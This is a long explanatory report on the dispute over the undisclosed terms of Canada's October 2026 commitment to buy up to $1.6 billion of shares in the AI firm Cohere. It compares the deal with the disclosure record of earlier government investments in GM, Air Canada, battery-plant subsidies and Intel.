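# The dispute over the undisclosed terms of Canada's investment in Cohere

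## Cohere and the federal government before October 2026

On 29 October 2026 the Canadian government committed up to $1.6 billion to buy shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that makes AI language models, and published only part of what it had agreed. Conservative MPs want to know how much of Cohere the public will own, what influence the money buys, and what guarantees stand behind the company's promises to Canada. Canada Development Investment Corporation (CDEV), which negotiated the purchase for the government, declined to disclose the terms, as McIntyre reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (2026). Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, took CDEV's side in late November: Riehl (2026), in *Q&A*, introduced an interview in which Solomon explained why taxpayers should not expect to learn more. (Sums here are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.)

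### What Cohere sells

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019. The company trains large language models, AI systems that read and write text, and sells them to businesses and governments along with software for using them. It has tried to set itself apart from the far larger OpenAI and Anthropic by focusing less on consumer applications, according to AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026).

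Cohere's main product is North, a workspace where employees set up AI agents for tasks such as summarising documents and handling email. BetaKit's *Cohere's new CFO on carving out space in a crowded AI market* explains that customers can install North on their own computers instead of using it on someone else's servers. This is much of its appeal to a bank or hospital, because client and patient records don't have to leave the organisation. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Cohere raises US$500M at US$6.8B valuation to fuel its AI agent push* that the bank RBC, the telecom company Bell and Saudi Arabia's STC Group had customised versions by August 2025.

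Cohere is small for its field. In August 2025 it had 450 people, and investors valued it at US$6.8 billion and OpenAI at a reported US$300 billion. Its co-founder Nick Frosst described the strategy as "ROI, not AGI", meaning that it aims to give customers a return now and does not pursue smarter-than-human AI. Francois Chadwick, the chief financial officer, told BetaKit that Cohere pays to train its models but does not carry its customers' full computing costs. Its reported annual rate of sales rose from US$35 million as of March 2024 to US$240 million at some point in 2025. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive, said in September 2025 that 85 to 90 percent of revenue came from outside Canada, down from 99 percent two years earlier.

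Cohere markets itself as a provider of "sovereign AI", a phrase with two easily confused meanings. The first is a customer's control over its own AI system. In Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), a joint announcement with Cohere, the companies promise that organisations will be able to choose, deploy and govern AI according to local laws, without depending on a single vendor. The second is a country's control over its supply of AI. Fortune (2026) describes national efforts in South Korea, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere to have local companies build powerful models on local infrastructure as an alternative to American and Chinese technology.

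A ministry that runs a model on its own machines keeps control of its data regardless of who owns the supplier. A public shareholding in Cohere is mainly relevant to other matters that ownership can affect, such as which country's law the company answers to, where its research staff work, and whether a foreign buyer could one day take the technology away.

### CDEV and its minister

CDEV is a Crown corporation, a government-owned company that operates at some distance from ministers. It advises the government on financial transactions, carries them out, and manages assets on the government's behalf. CDEV's *Financial and commercial expertise for lasting prosperity* reports $75 billion in these assets across eight portfolio companies, and $10.8 billion in dividends returned to Canada since 2010.

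CDEV states that an independent board of directors runs the corporation and is accountable to Parliament through the Minister of Finance. Solomon, who holds the AI portfolio, has been the minister explaining the Cohere investment in public, but the body that negotiated it reports through the Minister of Finance, not through him.

### Public money for computing, 2024 and 2025

The federal government made its first large commitment to Cohere on 6 December 2024, when Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, announced up to $240 million for compute, the chips and data centres that AI systems run on. The commitment did not include buying shares. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), the money would help Cohere raise enough private capital to give its partners a reason to build a new multi-billion-dollar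 data centre in Canada, which Cohere and other firms could use. The $240 million came from a $700 million allocation for commercial data centres, part of a $2 billion compute strategy that the government had released the day before.

On the first day, the public learned the investment's maximum amount, its purpose and the programme it came from. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, noted that the size and location of the data centre were yet to be announced. The builder was CoreWeave, a cloud computing company from New Jersey.

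Some Canadian data-centre operators objected to the choice because a federal programme was helping to finance a capital project for an American rival. Frosst said Cohere had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. A senior government official told The Logic that the choice had been Cohere's to make, that no other Canadian AI firm was big enough on its own to justify new construction, and that the deal would probably remain a one-off in size and structure. The official's answer is reasonable on economic grounds, but it is a weaker defence of the word "sovereign" in the programme's name, since an American company would build and run the facility.

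Anita Anand, by then the innovation minister, finalised the funding on 20 March 2025. The announcement (Government of Canada, 2025) added that Cohere's project would cost $725 million in total, which makes the federal share at most about a third. BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre* reported that the project would pay for computing time at the new centre to train some of Cohere's models in Canada. The site also became public. According to an environmental notice, the Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*, the centre is in Cambridge, Ontario, and Cohere is the anchor tenant.

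Ministers had called the money an "investment" on both occasions, but the same notice uses the more exact term "contribution". In federal usage, a contribution is a payment with conditions on how the recipient spends it, and it gives the government no ownership. Officials did not say in either announcement or in the notice whether Cohere must repay any of the $240 million.

### A customer, a bank and a promise

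The relationship widened in 2025. In August, the Government of Canada announced a partnership with Cohere in *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). It also signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding to explore using Cohere's tools in the public service. The memorandum did not commit the government to buying anything.

On 24 September 2025, the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a state-owned bank that lends to Canadian businesses and invests in them, and Nexxus Capital Management together bought US$100 million of shares in Cohere. People tend to forget this purchase when they discuss the 2026 deal. It was a late addition to the previous month's US$500 million round and brought the company's valuation to US$7 billion.

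Neither BetaKit nor Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reported how much of the US$100 million came from BDC and how much from the other investor. The bank's portfolio page, BDC's *Cohere*, lists the year and the fund that made the investment, but no amount or percentage. Even if BDC had supplied the entire US$100 million, it would have bought only about 1.4 percent of a company worth US$7 billion. A federally owned bank was thus a Cohere shareholder a year before the October 2026 announcement, and outsiders could work out only the upper limit of its stake. The Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which invests the pension money of federal employees, was also a shareholder and had invested again in the August round.

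BDC's purchase coincided with ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal where ministers repeatedly praised Cohere. In a closing speech, Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, said, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion." BetaKit reported no sum or method with the statement. Over a year later, in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, Scott (2026) treated the speech as the signal of a dramatic change in policy under Prime Minister Mark Carney. Scott had the benefit of hindsight, and a listener in September 2025 could as easily have expected more contracts or another contribution.

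The government also named Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, to the 28-member task force that advised it on a new national AI strategy.

### The merger with Aleph Alpha

On 24 April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha, an AI company based in Heidelberg, Germany, announced a plan to combine. Aleph Alpha had stopped building its own foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other applications run) in mid-2024 and turned to software that helps clients build chatbots and other applications. Cohere brought its models to the combination, and Aleph Alpha brought research staff and long-standing customers in European government and industry.

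Cohere and Aleph Alpha called their deal an alliance, but Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported it as a purchase by Cohere at an undisclosed price. The reported ownership split also suggests a purchase. Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*, cited a report in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Cohere's shareholders would get 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's 10 percent. The combined company would keep Cohere's name and have its headquarters in Canada. The Canadian and German governments backed the deal.

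Cohere also said that it would remain Canadian-owned. This is harder to check than the location of its head office because Cohere is a private company and need not publish a list of its shareholders and their stakes. The American chip makers Nvidia and AMD and the American software company Salesforce already held shares. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets and a major investor in Aleph Alpha, was about to join them.

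As part of the merger, Schwarz Group committed €500 million (about US$600 million) to Cohere's next financing round, the Series E, and agreed to lead it. A lead investor usually negotiates a round's main terms. The federal government later invested in the same round. Schwarz Digits, the group's technology arm, described the commitment as "structured financing" but did not describe the structure. The term loosely refers to money that comes with arrangements more complicated than a plain purchase of shares.

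The merger plan announced in April still needed approval from shareholders and public authorities. The companies did not sign the merger agreement until 16 September 2026, at that year's ALL IN conference. Potter (2026) reported in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* that regulators had yet to approve it then. By 2 November, McIntyre was describing the two firms as recently merged.

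### The strategy that allowed for stakes

Between the plan and the signature, the government changed its policy on owning technology companies. Its strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, set up a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund. Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026), who obtained a version of the strategy before its release, reported that the fund was meant to close a "scaleup capital gap" in which promising Canadian AI firms struggle to raise large sums at home once they outgrow their first investors, and some leave. The fund would offer "flexible growth capital" and could "at times" take equity stakes, or shares in companies. The government added that the Canada Strong Fund, its $25 billion sovereign wealth fund, might make similar investments.

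Until then, the government had largely refrained from buying shares in startups itself, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*. It gave companies grants and loans, and it put money into venture capital firms, which chose the companies to invest in. Solomon argued for changing this so that Canadians would share in the gains from the technology. Officials gave a second reason in the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), where they complained that too much Canadian innovation ends up in foreign hands and grows elsewhere, and described the country's dependence on foreign computing as a weakness.

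Industry reaction was mixed. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, called the stakes "an unusual step". He doubted that having the government as a shareholder would encourage anyone to grow a company in Canada, and he disliked leaving such choices to officials' discretion. Lucy Hargreaves, who heads the advocacy group Build Canada, said the government was acting as a venture capitalist when it should be freeing private capital to do that job. Patrick Pichette, a partner at the investment firm Inovia Capital, favoured concentrating public resources on fewer companies. He had an interest in the matter, having joined Cohere's board in 2025 when Inovia co-led its financing. Ben Bergen, who speaks for Canada's venture capital and private equity firms, welcomed the fund on the understanding that it would invest on market terms and take minority positions to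 attract private money.

The strategy did not announce a stake in Cohere, but it left few other candidates for one. Officials wrote that Canada had one of only a handful of the world's frontier model companies, and they listed Cohere first among the country's makers of models and tools. The strategy gave no indication of how large the investment would be. Its whole fund was $500 million, to be spread over a number of firms, and Scott pointed out that the October commitment to Cohere alone was triple that.

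Reports of talks about a federal investment in Cohere appeared in September 2026, the month in which the merger agreement was signed. By then the government had financed Cohere's computing, explored becoming its customer and bought some of its shares through BDC. Hargreaves later complained that Ottawa was becoming owner, funder, customer and regulator of the same companies, a complaint that Soltys (2026) put to Solomon in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*. Most of those roles predate the October deal.

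### What a buyer of shares agrees to

A grant is the simplest way for a government to support a company. It may come with conditions, but the company does not repay it. With a loan, the company owes a fixed sum plus interest by a set date, whether it does well or badly. A share has no repayment date or guaranteed return. Its holder owns part of the company, gains if the company becomes more valuable, and can lose everything if it fails, because lenders are paid before shareholders.

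An outsider can learn more from the headline figure for some kinds of funding than for others. The size of a grant is most of its cost to the public. To estimate the cost of a loan, one also needs the interest rate and the repayment schedule. Knowing only the size of a share purchase, an outsider can tell almost nothing about what the buyer received, because that depends on the price and the rights attached to the shares.

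An invented company makes the vocabulary easier. Suppose its owners and a new investor agree that it is worth $80 million, and the investor puts in $20 million. The $80 million is the pre-money valuation, the price of the company before the new cash arrives. Add the cash and the post-money valuation is $100 million. The investor's share is the investment divided by the post-money figure:

$20 million ÷ $100 million = 20 percent.

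If the $80 million had been the post-money valuation, the same cheque would have bought 25 percent. The stake is therefore uncertain when a press report gives a valuation without specifying whether it is pre-money or post-money. Later rounds will also shrink the percentage as the company issues new shares to others.

A company can divide its shares into classes with different rights. Ordinary (or common) shares typically go to founders and staff, while investors in private companies usually get preferred shares, which carry extra protections. Some classes have ten votes a share and some have none, so an investor who owns a fifth of a company's value can control far more or far less than a fifth of the votes.

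The investor may pay the $20 million in instalments, called tranches. The contract often ties the release of a tranche to a milestone. For example, the investor might pay $10 million at signing and $10 million when the company reaches a certain level of sales. It matters a good deal who decides whether the company has met the milestone, and whether the second tranche buys shares at the original price or a new one.

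A liquidation preference determines who gets paid first if the company is sold or wound up. Suppose an investor put in $20 million for 20 percent of a company that is later sold for only $30 million, with no debts. With ordinary shares, the investor would receive $6 million. With a preference equal to the original investment, the investor would receive $20 million and everyone else would divide the remaining $10 million. If the company sold for more than $100 million, the investor could normally convert to ordinary shares and receive more by taking 20 percent of the price instead. Some contracts give the investor both the $20 million and 20 percent of what is left, which comes to $22 million in the $30 million sale. Two investors with the same percentage can therefore receive very different amounts, and the difference is largest when the company has done poorly.

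Besides votes, an investor can influence the company in two main ways, through a board seat or a veto right. A board seat lets the investor choose one of the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets and see the company's confidential figures. This influence is limited because a director has one vote among several and, under Canadian law, owes loyalty to the company, even where that conflicts with the investor's wishes. A veto right covers fewer decisions but gives the investor more power over them, because the company cannot take the decisions listed in the contract, commonly a sale of the company or the creation of a new class of shares, without the investor's consent. The right depends on the contract rather than the size of the stake, so an investor with 2 percent may have one that an investor with 20 percent lacks.

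## What earlier government investments in companies disclosed, 2009 to 2025

CDEV had handled company shares for the federal government long before the Cohere deal. *Creating value for Canadians*, CDEV's timeline of its work, lists negotiating the sale of the government's Chrysler shares in 2011, selling the government's last General Motors (GM) shares in 2015 and designing a loan programme for large employers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The public record of these deals provides a standard for judging CDEV's refusal to disclose the Cohere terms. How much information is public depends partly on whether the company was publicly traded or private.

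Securities law requires listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, to publish information that would matter to someone deciding whether to buy or sell, so that insiders cannot trade on what others don't know. In the United States, a listed company that signs an important contract outside its ordinary business normally has four business days to describe it in a Form 8-K, filed with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Canadian rules also require listed companies to disclose important changes promptly. A private company such as Cohere has no public market for its shares and generally has no such duty. It must give shareholders the information that company law and their contracts entitle them to, but it can usually keep the rest confidential.

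This duty falls on the company, not on a government that invests in it. A government can publish the terms of its own purchase even if the company doesn't have to, unless it has promised confidentiality. So for each earlier deal, it matters who published a term and whether they had to.

### General Motors and Chrysler, 2009

In late 2008 GM and Chrysler asked the US government for emergency financing. Canada and Ontario joined the rescue to keep their share of the companies' production, and the federal government paid two-thirds of the Canadian part. Canada and Ontario lent $13.7 billion, including $10.8 billion to GM and its Canadian subsidiary, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Support to the Automotive Sector* (2014). Export Development Canada, a Crown corporation that mainly finances exporters, made the loans on the government's behalf.

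Ottawa had agreed with GM to swap most of the loans for shares, and it announced the size of the stake before it received the shares. In a June 2009 backgrounder, the Government of Canada (2009) put the GM package at up to US$9.5 billion. Once GM left bankruptcy, Canada and Ontario would hold 11.7 percent of the new company, along with US$403 million in preferred shares and a loan of up to US$1.3 billion to the Canadian subsidiary. They could also appoint one independent director. The conditions included limits on dividends and executive pay, a minimum level of cash and a right to audit the company.

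GM published far more. On 10 July 2009 a new company bought most of the old GM's assets out of bankruptcy, and within four business days it filed a description of the arrangements. General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2009) reported that the company had issued 58,368,644 of its 500 million ordinary shares to Canada's holding company, which matches the 11.7 percent Ottawa had announced. Canada's preferred shares carried a 9 percent annual dividend and a liquidation preference of US$25 each. The filing also gave the Canadian loan's interest rate, maturity date and collateral.

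Canada's influence over GM was public too. Until GM sold shares to the public, Canada could name one of GM's 13 directors if Canada kept at least half of its original holding. During that period, GM also needed Canada's written consent to sell substantially all of its assets, wind itself up, or issue ordinary shares for less than they were worth, as long as Canada held at least 5 percent. GM attached the whole shareholders' agreement to the filing. Anyone could therefore look up the size of Canada's stake in GM and the influence that came with it, two of the things that Conservative MPs later asked about Cohere.

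The new GM was a private company when it published all this, and in a filing that November it called itself "a voluntary filer". But it had less freedom than "voluntary" suggests. Investors still held the old GM's bonds, and stood to be repaid mostly from the old company's shares in the new one. The SEC's *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2009) allowed the old GM to stop filing annual and quarterly reports on condition that the new GM made most of the disclosures expected of a listed company. By October, the new GM was publishing amendments to its Canadian loan agreement, down to the wording of definitions. Cohere has no bankrupt predecessor whose creditors need such information, so GM is a less close precedent than it appears.

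Canada Development Investment Corporation (CDEV) made its own disclosures after GM listed its shares in November 2010, because American law requires large shareholders in listed companies to report their holdings. In February 2011, CDEV and the subsidiary that held the shares filed a *Schedule 13G* reporting 140,084,746 shares, or 8.98 percent of the company. By then, GM had split each share into three and Canada had sold some. CDEV also disclosed that it had to vote for a board nominee chosen by the health trust for GM's retired workers, and that it could not sell its shares to another carmaker without the GM board's consent.

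The Canada Development Investment Corporation (CDEV) and the government continued to publish figures as they sold their shares. CDEV told the finance minister in its *Annual Report 2011* that it had sold its Chrysler stake to Fiat for US$140 million. The Department of Finance Canada's *Government of Canada Announces the Divestiture of its Remaining Shares* (2015) named Goldman Sachs as the buyer of the last 73,389,831 GM shares and left further details to the reports that securities regulators required. An accompanying backgrounder, the Government of Canada's *Divestiture of the Government's Remaining Shares in General Motors* (2015), said that $9.8 billion in loans had originally been exchanged for 175,105,932 post-split ordinary shares and the preferred shares.

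The public record was less complete on what GM had promised Canada. The company had agreed to keep a certain proportion of its North American production in the country, which it called a "vitality commitment". The Truth About Cars' *The Clock Is Ticking For GM's Oshawa Plant* (2013) described the proportion only as "widely reported" to be 16 percent, but took the duration from the documents for GM's share offering. The commitment would last until GM repaid its loan or until the end of 2016, whichever came later. The Auditor General, who audits the government for Parliament, also used 16 percent as Canada's share of GM's production. The audit mentioned further targets for engines, transmissions, capital spending and research but did not give the figures.

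GM's July 2009 filing implies that Export Development Canada could demand early repayment of its loan if GM broke the production commitment. But GM Canada repaid the loan in full in April 2010, more than six years before the commitment expired, which ended that remedy. The Canadian Operational Continuation Agreement, a separate contract between GM, Canada and Ontario, may have included other remedies. GM mentioned this contract in its October filing but did not attach it. MPs asking how Cohere's commitments would be enforced have reason to ask how long any remedy lasts, as well as whether there is one.

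Reporting on the results was worse than reporting on the original terms. The Auditor General's staff found it "impossible" to get a complete picture of the assistance, how much it had helped the companies, and the sums recovered and lost. Each government body had reported on its own part, and nobody was responsible for combining these reports for Parliament. The government had never collected some of the information, so commercial confidentiality was not the main obstacle. Industry Canada, the department overseeing the rescue, had no documentation of how GM used more than $528 million it received for general corporate purposes.

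The government published an early estimate of its losses. It valued the GM shares it received for $9.8 billion in loans at $3.2 billion, and recorded its two-thirds share of the $6.6 billion difference, or $4.4 billion, as an expense in its 2009–10 accounts. By 2014 the two governments had recovered about $5.4 billion of the $13.7 billion they lent to both companies.

The audit also set a minimum standard for future rescues, under which Canadians and their MPs need to know how much help a company received, whether it is following its restructuring plan, whether the expected results are being achieved and how much money the government recovers. The standard does not cover board seats, voting rights or share prices, and it concerns large companies in financial difficulty, which Cohere is not. Critics of the Cohere secrecy can fairly cite it to argue for reporting of results, but it gives little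 support for disclosing the negotiated terms.

Industry Canada agreed to publish a consolidated account and released the ten-page *Summary report on Canada's support for the restructuring of General Motors* (2014), but problems with disclosure continued. In 2018 the government wrote off $2.6 billion in unpaid principal and interest as a single line in the public accounts, without naming the borrower, as Kirby complained in *Canadian taxpayers' secretive $2.6-billion gift to Chrysler* (2018). CBC News had to ask officials which company it was. A researcher for the Canadian Taxpayers Federation, a group that campaigns against such subsidies, described e-mailing the finance department every year for updated bailout figures and then doing the calculations without help. Kirby's article and the researcher's account are both openly hostile to the bailout, but they are consistent with the Auditor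 General's findings.

The audit does not mention any commercial damage from disclosure, though its authors were not looking for it.

### Air Canada, 2021

The pandemic grounded much of Air Canada's fleet, and on 12 April 2021 the airline agreed a support package with the government. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that it was worth up to $5.879 billion. Most of this was loans, but $500 million was for shares, bought by the Canada Enterprise Emergency Funding Corporation (CEEFC), a CDEV subsidiary that ran the pandemic loan programme for large employers.

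CEEFC's *Assistance will protect Canadian air travellers, jobs, and regional service* disclosed that the corporation was buying 21,570,942 Class B voting shares in Air Canada at $23.17933 each, a price Air Canada (2021) also published. According to the Government of Canada's *Details of Financial Support to Air Canada* (2021), this was 15 percent below the recent trading price.

CEEFC also received 14,576,564 warrants in return for making the loans. Each warrant gave it the right to buy one Air Canada share for $27.2698 within ten years. If CEEFC used them all, the government would own 14.1 percent of the airline's Class B shares. The public could therefore see both the current purchase and how much the stake might grow.

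Air Canada disclosed its commitments along with the financial terms in an announcement that World Airline News reprinted in *Air Canada and Government of Canada conclude agreements on liquidity program* (2021). The airline agreed to keep employment at or above its level on 1 April 2021, to accept restrictions on dividends, share buybacks and executives' pay, and to complete its purchase of 33 Airbus A220 aircraft built in Quebec. The announcement also mentioned limits on transferring the government's shares and warrants and a cap on the government's use of the warrants.

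With these details, outsiders could estimate what the package would cost. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who provides Parliament with independent financial analysis, did so in *Financial Support for Air Canada*. The report's model relied mainly on the published terms, Air Canada's public statements and the airline's past share prices, but it still needed several assumptions. A similar estimate for Cohere would also have to assume the share price.

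Much of this openness was due to securities law. Air Canada was listed in Toronto and would have had to disclose a financing of this size whatever the government preferred. The share price was also less sensitive than a private company's, because anyone could look up Air Canada's market price and apply the discount. CEEFC still issued its own detailed statement rather than relying on the airline's disclosure.

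Air Canada withdrew from the public financing even though the terms had been disclosed, announcing its decision on 19 November 2021, about seven months after the deal. In January 2022 it bought back about 7.3 million warrants from CEEFC, according to Canaccord Genuity (2022), CEEFC's financial adviser. The airline's recovery is only weak evidence that publishing the terms was harmless, because it resulted much more from the return of passengers than from disclosure.

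### The Volkswagen and Stellantis contracts, 2023 to 2025

The federal government promised subsidies, rather than buying shares, to bring electric-vehicle battery plants to Ontario, and it was much more protective of the contracts. The Western Standard reported that Volkswagen could receive up to $13.2 billion from Ottawa, plus $500 million from Ontario, for a factory in St. Thomas. The two governments promised up to $15 billion in production support for a Windsor plant owned by Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Chrysler vehicles, and the battery maker LG. Each project had one contract to support construction and another to subsidise every battery produced, according to a committee speech republished on openparliament.ca.

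The public thus knew the maximum cost of the contract but not its wording. The House of Commons industry committee began seeking the Volkswagen terms in March 2023. According to minutes in the House of Commons of Canada's *INDU Committee Meeting*, Conservative MP Brad Vis first moved for papers showing the total cost and the number of jobs the government expected. The committee later ordered unredacted copies of the contract.

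MPs then agreed to read the contract under unusually strict rules, according to House of Commons of Canada records. The documents would be available in the clerk's office for at least 48 hours before a meeting on 17 May, and permanent committee members could make an appointment to see them. The clerk would supervise members, who could not bring a phone or take notes. At the closed meeting, the minister and officials would answer questions for two hours while members consulted numbered paper copies, which the clerk would collect and destroy afterwards. Andy Fillmore, a Liberal MP who assisted the industry minister in Parliament, said the rules were for "protecting the integrity of the contract".

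Even then, MPs did not see the whole contract. The committee had ordered an unredacted copy, but Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, said in an exchange on openparliament.ca that Volkswagen had redacted parts of it before members read it. The public could not tell what had been redacted.

Under this arrangement, the public also had to rely on rival descriptions of the contracts. Perkins told the Western Standard that the contract lacked "a clause that protects Canadian jobs" and that the government was hiding a bad bargain. In a later speech, recorded on openparliament.ca, Perkins said the government had promised nearly all the jobs at the subsidised plants to Canadians, and cited a letter from construction unions protesting the use of international workers at the Windsor site. Perkins had read the contracts but was a political opponent of the people who signed them. People without access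 to the contract could not check the claim about the missing clause, and ministers could not easily disprove it without quoting a document they wanted to keep confidential.

According to the House of Commons of Canada, Perkins moved for the government to produce unredacted copies of battery agreements with Stellantis, LG, Volkswagen and others. In a November 2023 debate published on openparliament.ca, an MP opposing publication argued that the contracts held sensitive information that competitors could exploit. The MP said Canada wins such factories by narrow margins, and companies expecting their contracts to be made public would choose Alabama, Mexico or Poland instead. This prediction is plausible, because Canada must keep bidding for plants and the next company would know what the last one got. However, the MP did not cite a company that had left or a contract whose disclosure had lost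 anyone business.

The argument over Stellantis resumed in October 2025, when the company announced that it would move Jeep Compass production to the United States, leaving its assembly plant in Brampton, Ontario, idle indefinitely, according to WardsAuto. The plant's workers now had a practical stake in what Stellantis had promised in return for federal support. The government gave a parliamentary committee a redacted version of its agreement with the company. A government witness told MPs that officials had redacted less than the Access to Information Act allows, and asked the MPs to discuss the details in a closed meeting, according to the House of Commons of Canada. The witness said that this respected the department's contractual obligations and followed the practice for earlier requests.

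The government then had to correct its account of who had wanted the redactions. The witness had told the committee on 25 November that Stellantis proposed them. In later testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada, the witness said that this had been an honest understanding at the time, and that Stellantis had agreed to the redacted version. When a government cites a company's confidentiality, including Cohere's, it is worth finding out whether the company asked for it or only agreed to it.

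Volkswagen and Stellantis are listed companies, yet their contracts stayed largely confidential. Listed companies must tell investors what could affect their share price, but they do not have to publish the text of every agreement. For a carmaker of Volkswagen's size, even a very large subsidy for one factory may not require that much disclosure.

### Intel, August 2025

Of the four cases, the US government's investment in the chip maker Intel is the most similar in purpose to the Cohere deal. Both governments wanted to support a domestic supplier of a technology they considered strategic, and both took a minority stake.

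Intel announced the agreement on 22 August 2025. The government would buy 433.3 million new ordinary shares, a 9.9 percent stake, for US$8.9 billion. The price of US$20.47 per share was below the market price. Intel also disclosed that US$5.7 billion would come from grants that the government had awarded it under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support American chip production, but had not yet paid. The other US$3.2 billion would come from an award for making secure chips for the government.

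Under the announced terms, the government would have no seat on Intel's board and no special rights to information. It agreed to vote with the board on matters that needed shareholders' approval, with limited exceptions. It also received five-year warrants to buy a further 5 percent of the company at US$20 a share, but could use them only if Intel no longer owned at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The warrants made it costlier for Intel to sell control of its factories, because the government could then buy more shares at a fixed price and dilute the other shareholders.

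In a securities filing a few days later, Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt the company's sales abroad and its chances of winning grants from other governments, and that the discounted shares would dilute existing shareholders. These risks come from the deal itself, and Intel did not say that publishing the price, the voting agreement or the warrants would damage it.

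As a listed company, Intel had little choice about disclosure. But its case shows that a government can reveal how it will vote its shares, and what would allow it to increase its stake, without publishing anything about the company's products or customers.

### Which comparisons with Cohere are fair

In all three earlier share purchases, GM, Air Canada and Intel, outsiders could learn the government's percentage stake or enough to calculate it. GM is the most useful comparison because Air Canada and Intel were listed companies. Ottawa announced its 11.7 percent stake in GM in its own backgrounder, before the new GM had filed anything. But the announcement revealed little, because the American government was publishing the planned ownership split at the same time and a bankruptcy court was overseeing the restructuring. The GM case therefore shows that Ottawa can publish its stake in a private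 company, but not that it would choose to when nobody else was going to.

The best reason for treating Cohere differently is that disclosing the size of a stake in a private company also reveals the company's valuation. If an investor pays $100 million for 5 percent, the deal values the company at $2 billion. Air Canada and Intel were publicly traded, so disclosing the stakes in them revealed nothing new about their valuations. Cohere could reasonably prefer to keep its valuation private while negotiating with other investors. This argument weakens once a financing round has closed, and Cohere's valuation had already become public in both of its 2025 share sales.

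The same reasoning does not apply to voting rights, board seats and vetoes. Publishing that Canada could block a sale of GM's assets did not reveal what those assets were worth. GM and Intel are fair comparisons on these points, even though their terms became public because of securities rules. CDEV could still argue that other investors would ask for the same rights if they knew about them, but that is a narrower objection than one about trade secrets.

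The battery contracts are a better guide to Cohere's commitments on jobs, headquarters and research than the share purchases are, because they also exchanged public money for promises about activity in Canada. They are a partial precedent for confidentiality, since the government also resisted publishing them and kept the full text from the public. But it let MPs read the Volkswagen contract in a closed room, so CDEV would be going further if it refused MPs even that.

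None of the four cases includes a documented example of a company or government losing business because the terms became public. This is limited evidence that disclosure is harmless, because GM, Air Canada and Intel had to disclose anyway, and two of them were in serious financial trouble when they took the money. A healthy private company with other investors to choose from might have refused a deal if its terms would be published, and these cases don't include deals that were refused.

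## The 29 October announcement: what was published and what was withheld

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the investment at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, on the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union. He called Cohere a Canadian success story and said that "now, Canada has a stake in it" (McLauchlan, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, 2026).

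The government's written announcement, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), was more cautious. It described a "commitment" to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares and called the investment "planned" and "a commercial investment", announced alongside private investors including Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz Group. The government would pay in stages, and there would be "regular reporting on progress" on the company's promises, including on jobs and investment in Canada. The release did not include the percentage of Cohere that Canada would own or any of the rights attached to its shares.

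Carney said Canada was investing on a "commercial basis" alongside private investors. This could mean that the government is paying the same price as those investors and getting the same rights, in which case their willingness to invest would be some evidence that the deal is fair. It could also mean only that the government hopes to make money, which it could not do with the $240 million contribution of 2024. The remark points towards the first meaning, but investors in the same round can have different terms, and Schwarz Group's "structured financing" may be an example.

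### The five commitments

The government listed five things that Cohere would do as part of the investment:

1. "Create at least 1,000 new high-paying Canadian technical jobs by 2030." The release has no starting headcount and no definition of "high-paying" or "technical".
2. "Commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030." The release doesn't specify which existing plans the new infrastructure would be additional to.
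3. "Maintain its Canadian incorporation and Canadian headquarters." This one has no end date.
4. "Invest in research partnerships in Canada and create opportunities for students and recent graduates." There is no amount or deadline.
5. "Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute", a federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI, on developing and using the technology safely. The word "keep" suggests that Cohere was doing this already.

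The jobs target is large for a company that had 450 people in August 2025. But without a baseline, outsiders can't tell whether Cohere has to subtract people who leave, or whether it can count those it hired before the deal or gained by buying other Canadian firms. The cost of each job depends on what the government's shares turn out to be worth, since it may be able to sell them. If the $1.6 billion were a grant for 1,000 jobs, it would be reasonable to object that each job costs $1.6 million.

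Cohere has to "commit" the $1.7 billion for computing by 2030, but may not have to spend it by then. A contract signed in 2030 for computing delivered over the following decade might count. Prime Minister Carney described a stronger commitment, saying that the company would invest at least that amount in new infrastructure, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026). The wording in the contract would show which version is right. The published commitment also leaves Cohere free to use a foreign supplier, as it did when it chose CoreWeave for the Cambridge data centre.

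Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, reported that Cohere plans to spend $4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. This figure is not among the five commitments, and Trinh did not report how much of it Cohere would spend in Canada. If much of it is for Canadian computing, the $1.7 billion minimum may require little beyond what Cohere already planned.

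A purely commercial investor would not ask for Canadian jobs or data centres unless they made the company more valuable. If meeting such commitments is costly to Cohere, it presumably wanted something in return, such as a higher share price or weaker rights for the government. If they cost Cohere nothing, Canada may have paid nothing for them, but they probably change little. Outsiders need the terms of the share purchase to tell which happened.

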